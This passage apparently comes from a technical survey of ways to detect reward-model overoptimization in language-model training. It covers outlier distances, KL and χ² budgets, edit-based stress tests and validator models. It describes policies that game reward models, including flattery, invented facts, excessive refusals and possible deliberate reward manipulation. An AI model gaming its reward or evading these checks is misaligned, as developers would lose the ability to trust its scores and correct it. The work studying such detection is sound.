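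The 2025 extension instead uses the Mahalanobis distance in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions. Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and examined their answers to prompts from 15 datasets. They report that for every combination of model and dataset, the answers that exploited the reward model were far from the reference answers, while the policy's normal answers stayed close.

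They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Assume that the true judgement is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and that the reward model has estimated the weights from the verdicts. The verdicts leave a range of plausible weights. If the representation averages zero, the lowest score that any of these weights would give an answer is

score − c × D

where c depends on how tightly the verdicts pin the weights down. The formula resembles the one for the Bayesian linear head, with reference answers in place of the training pairs. On these assumptions, D tells a developer how wrong a score could be, but not whether it is wrong. The assumptions also exclude any fault that the representation leaves out.

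### From distances to an alarm

If the reference answers' representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the representation has dimensions. A developer can then convert each distance into the probability that a reference answer lies at least that far out. In two dimensions, this probability is exp(−D²/2), which gives 29% for answer H and about 1 in 77,000 for answer J. In 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for reference answers and exceeds 168 for 1% of them.

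Miao and colleagues flag every answer with a probability below 1% and call the flagged share of the policy's answers the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. If the policy has not changed, 500 answers should produce about 5 flags, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 2.2. The probability of 12 or more flags is then about 0.5%. A normal approximation gives 0.1%, which is too low because flag counts are skewed. The calculation assumes one answer to each of 500 prompts. With ten answers to each of 50 prompts, one odd prompt could produce several flags.

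The expected count of 5 flags also depends on a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which takes many reference answers in 128 dimensions. With only 500, random errors in the estimate would raise the average D² of a new reference answer to 173, and more than half of the answers from an unchanged policy would exceed the cut-off of 168. Even with 5,000 reference answers, about 2% would exceed it, so the developer should expect 10 flags in 500, and 12 would be unremarkable.

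Two steps in Miao and colleagues' procedure cast further doubt on the nominal 1%. They discard the most extreme reference answers so that the rest look closer to normally distributed, but this narrows the fitted spread, so more fresh answers fall outside it. They also apply a further mapping to the representations, partly to make bad answers stand out more. The distances can still be useful after these steps, but a chi-squared table may no longer give the right cut-off.

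The developer could set a safer cut-off by keeping 1,000 reference answers out of the fit, calculating their distances and using the tenth largest. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and its false-alarm rate is 1%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points.

Counting outliers is a weak test for a mild change that affects many answers. Suppose one of 128 uncorrelated numbers records whether an answer contains a list, and the share of answers with lists rises from 8% to the 50% that Eisenstein and colleagues saw in their conversation task. A list then adds about 11.5 to D², raising it from roughly 127 to 139, still well below the cut-off of 168. Only about 4% of the answers with lists would exceed it. A batch of 500 would produce about 12 flags, barely enough for an alarm, although nearly half of the policy's answers had changed. But the average of that one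 number would have moved by about 35 times its standard error. A developer should therefore compare the averages of the two sets of answers as well as counting outliers.

### Which faults the outliers revealed

In their experiments on four models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify bad answers. They gave it each prompt and answer and asked it to look for three faults: severe repetition, refusal of harmless requests out of excessive caution, and long digressions from the question. All three are conspicuous, and a competent reference policy seldom shows them. An invented statistic in an otherwise ordinary answer fits none of these descriptions, so the instructions would not have led GPT-4 to mark it. The experiments therefore show that conspicuous faults lie far from the reference answers, but don't measure how many inconspicuous ones lie among those answers.

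GPT-4 may also miss the same mistakes as the reward model. Miao and colleagues rely on earlier work for evidence of how well GPT-4 agrees with people. They show the separation in plots, without an AUROC or counts of misses and false alarms, so it is hard to judge how much better their detector is than a simpler one.

Miao and colleagues report that the outlier share was low early in training and rose sharply later, when outliers also appeared in plots of the compressed space. The two had to coincide because they measure the same thing. GPT-4's direct comparisons of answers are better evidence. When the policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, its win rate over the reference policy declined late in training, in the same part of the run as the rise in outliers. Miao and colleagues don't give the number of steps between the rise and the decline. They also used the outlier share to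 decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. On two datasets, the stopped policy did better than one that continued training and one trained with a KL penalty. This is the most practical evidence in favour of the method, though GPT-4 again judged the answers. They plot the outlier share on all 15 datasets for Llama2-7B, but on only three for each of the other models.

The pattern did not appear in an ordinary reward model's representation, where outliers were more scattered and did not reliably coincide with the answers that GPT-4 had marked. Miao and colleagues conclude that their outlier test applies only in the bottleneck's compressed space. The choice of distance measure also mattered. In a comparison using Llama2-7B and one dataset, the straight-line distances of good and bad answers overlapped heavily, and cosine distances, which compare only directions, were close to zero for nearly all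 answers.

A developer therefore can't expect an existing reward model's internal representation to work as a detector, and would have to train a bottleneck model on the same panel verdicts. The existing reward model can stay in use, since Miao and colleagues also used a bottleneck model to monitor policies trained against ordinary reward models. When they subtracted a multiple of D from the training score, the outlier share stayed low throughout, but the policy was learning to keep D small, so D was no longer an independent warning. Using the bottleneck model only for monitoring avoids this problem.

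### The policy's own hidden states

The policy also computes internal representations, called hidden states, of each answer it writes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that two answers' hidden states were more similar on average when people had given both answers the same label, preferred or rejected, than when the labels differed. This gap was wider in deeper layers. Answers with more similar hidden states also tended to have closer reward scores.

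This finding makes it plausible that the policy's states could help detect drift, but it concerns answers that already had labels. It does not show that answers with unusual states have misleading scores. The relation to reward scores could be a drawback, because those scores include the reward model's mistakes.

The method built on this finding corrects the reward model during training instead of warning of drift. It gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as an extra input and retrains the final scoring layers at every step. For each prompt, it uses the reward model's own scores to label the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If all the answers are familiar except one that the reward model badly overrates, the update teaches it to prefer that answer more strongly. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, the trained policies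 did 5.2% to 8.0% better than those trained with the same algorithm without the method. This gain is evidence about the policies, but it came without any outside check on the reward model's errors.

Distances between the policy's states are also hard to compare over the course of training, because the policy changes and the same text produces different states at step 100 and step 1,000. Passing every answer through the frozen reference policy would avoid this.

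### Does calibration survive a changing policy?

A reward model may score novel outputs wrongly, and the relation between novelty and scoring error is best measured during training, on answers whose quality is known. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this with mathematics problems. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model from their own company, FuturixAI, gives the probability that a solution is correct. They adjusted it with two parameters, fitted on 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models, and then froze it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against this judge for 100 steps, producing 25,600 solutions, and checked those solutions against an answer key that did not influence the training.

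The judge's calibration error over all these solutions was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same language model but took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions. Throughout the run, the better judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true share of correct solutions, and the comparison judge's stayed 9 to 13 points below. Neither gap grew the way it would have if the policy had been learning to exploit the judge's errors.

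The result shows that a judge can remain calibrated on a policy it has never seen while that policy changes. No overoptimization occurred in this short run, so the run didn't test whether calibration would survive it. The result is also limited to a judge much larger than the policy and a task with definite answers.

Calibration was worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy on only the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed. The judge gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Its AUROC for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones was still 0.89, compared with 0.956 in the first run, so its ranking of solutions worsened less than its calibration.

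A simple explanation fits the direction of the error in both runs. About 36% of the solutions used to calibrate the judge were correct. When a solution has no clear sign either way, the judge should fall back on roughly that rate, which is too low for a policy that solves most of its problems and too high for one that solves few. The calibration set had also contained hard problems, but in a different proportion, so a check for whether each solution is unusual could miss this shift.

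Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend refitting the two parameters on about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems. A developer whose costly judgement comes from a panel would need new verdicts to do this. Their measurement also needed an answer key at every step, so it is useful for studying reward models, but the developer could not run it as a detector.

### Novelty without harm, and harm without novelty

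An unusual answer can be an improvement. Training is meant to change the policy, so some novelty is a sign that it is working. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's first experiment, the policy's average solution to a set of test problems grew from 837 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,056, and its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key itself, with no learned judge to exploit, produced solutions averaging 1,049 tokens and reached 76.9% accuracy. Any detector sensitive to length could have raised an alarm in both runs, even though accuracy improved. On the rent-control question, the policy might find a compromise between tenants and landlords that no early draft contained. That answer would be far from the reference answers, but the panel might prefer it to all of them.

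The opposite mistake, missing a real fault, is more dangerous because it raises no alarm. A fault that the reference policy already had will look familiar. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the original policies already invented details, most of the time, when asked about things that do not exist, and training against the Qwen-based reward model made this slightly more common. A detector fitted to the original policies' answers would treat such inventions as normal.

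Other faults don't show up in the representation. Of the programs that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge rated more than 90% likely to be correct, only 74% passed their tests. They point out that a model that reads code without running it can't detect a rare input that makes the code fail. A correct program and an incorrect one can look equally ordinary to such a judge and lie equally close to the reference answers.

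The information bottleneck may make this problem worse even as it makes conspicuous faults easier to find. Suppose the panel's old pairs rarely contained false claims about housing law, or contained them equally often in preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy about the law would then not have helped predict the verdicts, and training would have removed it from the compressed list. If a later policy began to misstate the law in fluent and balanced answers, those answers would have small distances from the reference answers and high scores.

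## Measuring how far the policy has moved

Distance checks inside the reward model can miss a policy that misstates housing law in fluent, balanced answers. The developer can also compare the whole policy with the reference policy, usually by KL distance. If quality always began to fall at the same KL distance, the developer could stop optimizing there without consulting the panel again.

### Calculating KL distance

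For best-of-n, the standard formula for the KL divergence from the reference policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 nats for n = 16. To derive it, we rank all the reference policy's possible answers by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 candidates all have to rank below it. The KL divergence is the average of this factor's logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the selected answers, for which ln u averages −1/n.

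*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives only an upper bound. It is accurate when the n candidates are almost certain to differ. If a policy can give only two equally likely answers, best-of-16 nearly always selects the higher-scoring one, and the true KL distance is 0.69 nats. Increasing n can never raise it above ln 2. The formula overestimates the distance by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single answer. For best-of-16 with no answer more likely than one in 100,000, the error is below 0.005 nats. Long answers about rent control should easily meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers do not. For such cases, the paper proposes an estimate that uses the reference policy's probability of the selected answer.

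The formula does not include the reward model, so best-of-16 moves the policy by 1.84 nats whether the developer ranks the candidates with an excellent reward model or with one that always scores the worst candidate highest.

Reinforcement learning has no comparable formula, so the developer has to estimate the distance from samples. They take answers written by the current policy, subtract each answer's log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under the current one, and average the differences. An answer with a log-probability of −210 under the current policy and −222 under the reference contributes 12 nats. According to *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025), this average is correct in expectation but noisy. It can even be negative, which a true KL distance never is. In the earlier example, the share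 of answers that open with a bulleted list rose from 50% to 90%, a distance of 0.37 nats. A single sampled answer contributes 0.59 nats if it opens with a list and −1.61 if it doesn't.

A common correction adds the ratio of the reference probability to the current probability, minus 1, to each answer's contribution. The added terms average zero and keep every contribution from being negative. But an answer that has become much less likely can dominate the estimate, because a log-ratio of −5 becomes a contribution of 142. Amini and colleagues instead calculate the exact distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities at each position in a sampled answer. In the bulleted-list example, every sample then contributes 0.37. They prove that this estimate is never noisier than the simple average. It was also the most stable in their experiment, which tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive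 film reviews.

### Fitted curves and their turning points

Gao and colleagues, who measured quality with a gold model, found that two simple curves described the gold score as the policy moved. Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and let R be the gain in gold score over the reference policy. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α mostly determines the early improvement, and β determines how quickly that improvement turns into decline. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

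| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

One caption in Gao and colleagues' paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but α/(2β) is the value of d at which the gold score peaks.

Small errors in the coefficients move the peak a long way. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats, or n of about 150. With β = 0.2, it peaks at 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. In reinforcement learning with α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.32 moves the peak from 20 nats to 70.

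The developer cannot obtain α and β from the reward model's scores, because both coefficients describe the gold score. Gao and colleagues also tried to model the reward model's score but found no satisfactory formula. The gold-score coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size, with β falling as the model grew, so the team could predict the gold score's peak for other sizes. But they used gold scores to fit that trend, and the amount of training data had a less regular effect.

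A few early ratings from the panel would not solve the problem, because the decline that β describes is too small to measure until the policy has moved further. Suppose the panel rates best-of-n answers at 0.25 nats and again at 1 nat, and each average rating has a standard error of 0.05. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the expected gains are 0.44 and 0.75. The resulting estimate of β has a standard error of 0.22, nearly as large as β.

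*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, the curve had half the error of a quadratic one. This supports the shape of the curve, but fitting it still required quality judgements at each distance.

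A developer also can't transfer a limit from best-of-n to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL distance, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Without a KL penalty, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, its square root, is almost proportional to the step count and gives little additional warning. A penalty kept the policy from moving as far but didn't improve its gold score at a given KL distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

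### A budget based on the number of verdicts

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should move, given how many comparisons its reward model learned from. In their simplified setting, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer has probability p of being suitable for a given prompt. If the reward model has M comparisons to learn from and the policy moves by at most K nats, the average gain in true quality is at most

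σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum is the limit set by how far the policy moves. Even a developer who knew the quality of every answer could gain at most σ√(2K) by moving it K nats. The second term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of m normally distributed values is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further cannot raise the maximum gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a cap on K that grows in proportion to ln(pM).

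Suppose M is 300,000 verdicts and p is 0.01. Then 2pM is 6,000, the budget is 8.7 nats, and the maximum gain is 4.2σ. With 3,000 verdicts, the budget is 4.1 nats and the maximum gain is 2.9σ. Collecting a hundred times as many verdicts therefore raises the maximum gain by only 45%.

These budgets depend on p, which nobody has measured. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure of how much the suitable answers to different prompts overlap. In their model, a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it. A real reward model also generalizes to answers that nobody compared, so p has to stand for the quality of that generalization, which a developer worried about drift doesn't know. The table shows the budget for three values of p, with the equivalent n for best-of-n.

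| Assumed p | 3,000 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.9 nats (n ≈ 18) | 6.4 nats (n ≈ 1,600) |
| 0.01 | 4.1 nats (n ≈ 165) | 8.7 nats (n ≈ 16,000) |
| 0.1 | 6.4 nats (n ≈ 1,600) | 11.0 nats (n ≈ 160,000) |

A tenfold error in p changes the budget by about 2.3 nats, which corresponds to a roughly tenfold change in n. The formula's ceiling also stays level beyond the budget, so it does not predict where quality starts to fall. If the reward model has learned a bad shortcut, quality could start to fall well within the budget.

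To test how the best achievable quality grows with M, the experiments used the 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained reward models of three sizes on varying numbers of these pairs. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain, though the advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the two larger reward models. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference, the fit was looser, at 95% to 96%.

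The fits leave a and b free, so they neither estimate p nor show that 8.7 nats is the right limit for 300,000 comparisons. Best-of-8,192 moves the policy by only 8.0 nats, which is below that limit. The team also used the gold scores to locate each peak. They found that the gold scores for individual prompts were not normally distributed, and they left human preferences and policy training to future work. The formula is better suited to showing that a plan would move the policy too far for its data than to certifying that a policy is safe.

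### Equal distances, unequal harm

KL distance measures how much the probabilities of answers have changed, regardless of what the answers contain. Suppose the reference policy cites a non-existent housing law in 0.1% of its answers, and training raises the rate to 10%. This adds 0.37 nats, the same as a rise in bulleted lists from 50% to 90%. A panel would certainly mind the invented laws but might not mind the lists. A policy that settles on one of eight equally common opening phrases moves by ln 8, or 2.1 nats, with no effect on quality. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a policy can move a long way without any change in reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

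*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies an extreme case in which the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. For example, an answer might have a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ under the reference policy and a reward-model score 10,000 points above average. Moving 1% of the policy's probability to this answer adds 100 points to the average score but only 0.44 nats to the KL divergence, and the other 99% of its answers stay as they were. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high score despite a KL penalty and be no more useful than the reference policy. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the theory is much more favourable, but they warn that future reward models may differ.

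An average over prompts can also hide large movements on a few of them. If the policy has moved 2 nats on 95 prompts and 60 nats on the other five, the average is 4.9 nats. A developer who looks at the distance for each prompt would at least know which five to read.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Researchers tried to detect bad policies by their distance from a good one before this method became common for language models. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced a benchmark for this called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have verified to perform acceptably but not optimally, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward.

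The policies, each trained on a flawed reward, controlled self-driving cars in a traffic simulation or set social-distancing rules in a simulated COVID epidemic. One author labelled them by their true reward and excluded the ambiguous ones, leaving 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. The detectors ran each policy in its simulation and, at regular intervals, compared its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero for identical probabilities, and took either the mean or the range over the run. The table gives the AUROC.

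| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals wrongly weighted | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic, speed used in place of commute time | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Traffic bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
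| COVID, political cost ignored | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector came close to chance on at least one task. The range did much better than the means on the COVID task, perhaps because it reacts to brief departures that an average dilutes. But that task had only six problematic and seven acceptable policies, or 42 pairs to rank, so the figures are rough. A developer who did not already know the flaw could not have known which detector to use.

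The same experiments give a reason to distrust extrapolation. For four of nine flawed rewards, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly as its neural network grew, which a trend fitted to smaller policies would not have predicted. For example, when the reward was average speed, small policies merged a self-driving car onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic. Policies above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never arrived.

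These jumps occurred between policies of different sizes, not from one training step to the next, and in simulations much simpler than language. Gao and colleagues found no such jump between their two policy sizes, which peaked at nearly the same KL distance. But two sizes are too few to rule one out, and they warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. A turning point measured with one policy may therefore not apply to a more capable one.

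### Replacing KL distance

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the trusted policy a "base policy" and reuses several of the same simulations. It defines reward hacking as optimizing a score that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour, with the result that the true reward ends up below the base policy's. It then replaces KL distance with a measure that differs in two ways.

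The first change is to compare the situations the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range. Comparing glucose levels would detect this change, which comparing only actions would miss. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they differ for AI agents that take many steps or hold long conversations.

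The second change is to use the χ² divergence, which is the average, over the current policy's outputs, of

(current probability / base probability) − 1

KL distance averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it gives much less weight to very unusual outputs than χ² divergence does. The bulleted lists and the invented laws each contributed 0.37 nats of KL distance, but their χ² divergences are 0.64 and 9.8 respectively.

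The χ² divergence also leads to a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the score and the true reward on the base policy's outputs, and gains are in standard deviations over those outputs, then

true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

A developer could estimate r from old verdicts if the panel had rated the reference policy's answers rather than only comparing them. The developer could calculate the rest without new verdicts. For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or 7.3 for n = 16. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees an improvement only if r is above about 0.76. The small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on ratings of summaries had a correlation of 0.48, too low for any guarantee. But if its scores and the ratings were jointly normal, best-of-16 would still improve quality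 by 0.85 standard deviations. Falling below the guarantee's threshold is therefore weak evidence of a problem, although staying above it would be good evidence of safety.

In reinforcement learning, the χ² divergence is also hard to estimate. A single answer with a log-ratio of 12 contributes about 163,000, so a few samples can determine the average. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, derived the divergence from its output, and used it as a penalty during training. They report the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose, where higher is better.

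| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no optimization | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL distance between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² divergence between situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

The new penalty helped most in the glucose task, where small changes in action accumulate. For the chatbot, its advantage was smaller than the variation between runs under the KL penalty. Both comparisons use the best weight for each penalty, which the team chose by looking at the true reward. The experiments show that χ² can restrain a policy better than KL distance, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test it as a way to detect drift.

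Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, protect the policy against possible errors in the reward model. They use KL distance to decide how large an error to allow for, instead of using it as a training penalty. The gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard algorithms. This use of KL distance doesn't require a fixed limit. It assumes only that the reward model deserves less trust as the policy moves.

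All these distances are measured from a policy that the developer considers acceptable. This reference policy is often a language model trained to imitate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that staying close to an imitation is a weaker constraint than staying close to the people themselves. An imitator trained on limited data gives some probability to actions that its demonstrators would never take, because the data don't rule them out, and a policy can adopt those actions with only a modest increase in KL distance. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action little probability unless there is strong evidence that the demonstrators might take it. Sometimes no action qualifies, and the policy then has to request help.

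## Testing the reward model directly

Disagreement, novelty and KL distance all describe the answers that a policy writes. A developer can also experiment on the reward model. They can edit an answer and score it again, score the policy with a model that wasn't used to train it, search for bad answers that score well, or train another policy on the same reward model. They can run these experiments without new panel verdicts, although some require them to read the answers produced.

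### Editing an answer and scoring it again

Suppose the reference policy answered the rent-control question in two plain paragraphs. A later policy gives a somewhat better argument as a bulleted list with bold headings, and the score rises from 1.0 to 3.8. To find out why, the developer has a language model write the two missing combinations: the old argument as a list and the new argument as paragraphs.

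| | Plain paragraphs | List with headings |
|---|---|---|
| Old argument | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| New argument | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The list format adds 1.6 points to the old argument and 2.2 to the new one, an average of 1.9. The new argument adds 0.6 points in paragraphs and 1.2 in a list, an average of 0.9. The two averages add up to the full gain of 2.8, so about two-thirds of it comes from the format.

The language model that does the rewriting may also smooth the wording, and the reward model may score smoother wording higher. This would distort the comparison if the language model rewrote only two of the four versions. It is safer to have the language model rewrite all four and then check that each still makes the same argument.

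Formatting can also really improve an answer, since a list may be easier to read. The panel's old verdicts give some idea of how much it matters. If the answer with a list won 55 of 100 old pairs that differed mainly in format, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the value of a list at ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. With only 100 pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, but even 0.6 is far below 1.9.

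The reward model is frozen during training, so a given edit to a given answer always changes the score by the same amount. But the policy changes how often it uses features such as lists. If a list adds 1.6 points on average, and the share of answers with lists rises from 8% to 50%, lists account for 0.42 × 1.6, or 0.67 points, of the rise in the average score. A developer can therefore measure the effects of twenty or thirty features before training and then only count the features during the run. The effects need occasional rechecking on current answers, because a feature may add more to one kind of answer than to another.

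In the opposite experiment, the developer keeps the style but damages the content, by reversing a claim about what the law allows, deleting the tenants' side of the argument or replacing a reason with an irrelevant one. The score should fall. If reversing the main claim lowers the score of the reference policy's answers by 1.5 points on average but lowers the score of the current policy's answers by only 0.3, the current policy is writing in a way that makes the score hardly depend on that claim.

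Language models used as judges have often failed this kind of test. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) tested five models commonly used as judges on 2,400 answers that had been deliberately damaged in 22 ways. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. They did better with a reference answer to compare against, which a contested public question doesn't have. Those judges are now old, and a trained reward model may behave differently, so the result is more a reason to run the test than a prediction of its outcome.

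Several tools now automate such edits. *RubricRobustness* damages answers by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text, and checks whether an automatic grader detects the damage. *Reward Auditor* makes changes that should not affect a reward model's judgement, such as swapping synonyms or altering the format, and tests whether that judgement gets systematically worse. *Judge Reliability Harness* generates both edits that preserve the meaning and edits that change it.

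### How well stress tests detect gaming

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that edits can serve as a detector. Its Evaluator Stress Test makes controlled changes to an output, checks whether they preserved its meaning, and separates the part of a score gain that depends on exploitable features from the part that depends on content. The language-model tests covered four tasks, two model sizes, two training methods and two judges. On 1,200 outputs that people had labelled, precision was 74.2% and recall 78.6%, so about one flag in four was false and the test missed about one case of gaming in five. The paper also reports that warnings came before quality declined.

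For games, simulated robots and other reinforcement learning tasks, Shihab and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. These figures need more caution than the ones for language models. The first version of the paper, published in July 2025 as *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives the same precision and recall on the same number of episodes, but attributes them to six detectors, none of which edits or perturbs anything. It is therefore unclear how far the reinforcement learning result supports stress tests. The language model figures appear only in the revised version of January 2026.

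Two of the six original detectors also require the true reward, so a developer who cannot consult the panel could not run them.

| Detector | What it measures | Needs the true reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Ratio of the score to the true reward | Yes | 82% | 87% |
| Proxy optimization | Correlation between the score and the true reward | Yes | 79% | 83% |
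| Reward tampering | Anomalies in the sequence of rewards | No | 72% | 75% |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of actions | No | 78% | 81% |
| Exploitation patterns | Scores outside the normal range | No | 75% | 80% |
| Wireheading | Unauthorized access to the reward calculation | No | 81% | 85% |

The two detectors that use the true reward contributed most. Removing either lowered the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.76, while removing any one of the other four left it at 0.79 or 0.80. Shihab and colleagues do not report how those four perform without the first two. Two of the four check for interference with the reward signal, which is a different problem from a policy that writes long, flattering answers without altering the scoring code.

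The revised version has a similar limitation, because the component that transfers directly between domains is the one that needs the costly judgement. Shihab and colleagues find that tracking the correlation between the score and the true reward transfers directly from games to language models, while the perturbations have to be redesigned for each domain. In the first version, they also acknowledge that their framework requires a well-defined true objective and is harder to apply where people disagree about the objective, as with rent control.

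An edit can reveal a dependence only on the feature that someone chose to change. In the rent-control example, the 0.9 points credited to the argument might come from better reasoning, or from a confident false claim about housing law that the reward model rewards. Nobody had tested for that claim, so the calculation counts it as content. A developer can widen the search by comparing the policy's current answers with the reference answers, listing every difference that has grown during training, and testing each one with an edit. This still misses differences that neither the developer nor the model used for the comparison detects.

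Other features cannot be changed without changing what the answer says. If the policy has started to give more weight to landlords' interests, removing the extra weight produces a different answer, and only the panel could say whether that answer should score higher or lower.

### A reward model kept out of training

Unlike edits, a validator doesn't require the developer to guess the fault. A validator is a separate reward model trained on the old verdicts but not used to train the policy. It can be much smaller than the reward model used for training, or start from a different language model. At regular intervals, the developer scores the same answers with both models and tracks the difference between their score gains.

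To see what the gap measures, let q be an answer's true quality, c the error that both models share, and a and b the errors specific to each:

training score = q + c + a

validator score = q + c + b

Optimization raises quality (q), the error both models share (c) and the training model's own error (a), because all three raise the training score. It doesn't tend to raise the validator's own error (b), which isn't part of that score, so the growth in the gap between the two models' scores estimates the growth in a. If all the parts are independent and normally distributed, selection divides the gain among q, c and a in proportion to their variances. With variances of 1 for q and 0.5 each for c and a, a 2-point rise in the training score consists of 1 point of quality, 0.5 of shared error and 0.5 of the training model's own error. The validator's score rises by 1.5 points, so the gap is 0.5.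 That is only half of the 1 point by which the training score now overstates the gain in quality.

Some gap between the training score and the validator score is normal even in a healthy run, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with ordinary best-of-64 selection, so a change in how the two scores move together is more informative than the gap itself. If the training score has risen by 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 points at three successive checks and the validator score by 0.8, 1.5 and 1.4, then the validator score showed no improvement from the last one-point rise in the training score.

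Validators can't detect errors they share with the reward model used in training. This is why the scores from Choudhury's extra reward models kept rising as his household agent got worse. A validator trained on the same panel's verdicts will also have learned any quirks in those verdicts, even if it started from a different language model. A flat or falling validator score is therefore stronger evidence for stopping training than a rising score is for continuing.

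### How a validator wears out

A validator stays informative only while nothing in the training depends on it. Suppose the developer has 20 equally good versions of the policy, and the validator's average score for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest-scoring version will, on average, look 0.37 points better than it is. A developer who picks it has selected partly for the validator's errors, so the validator's score for that version can no longer be used to check the choice.

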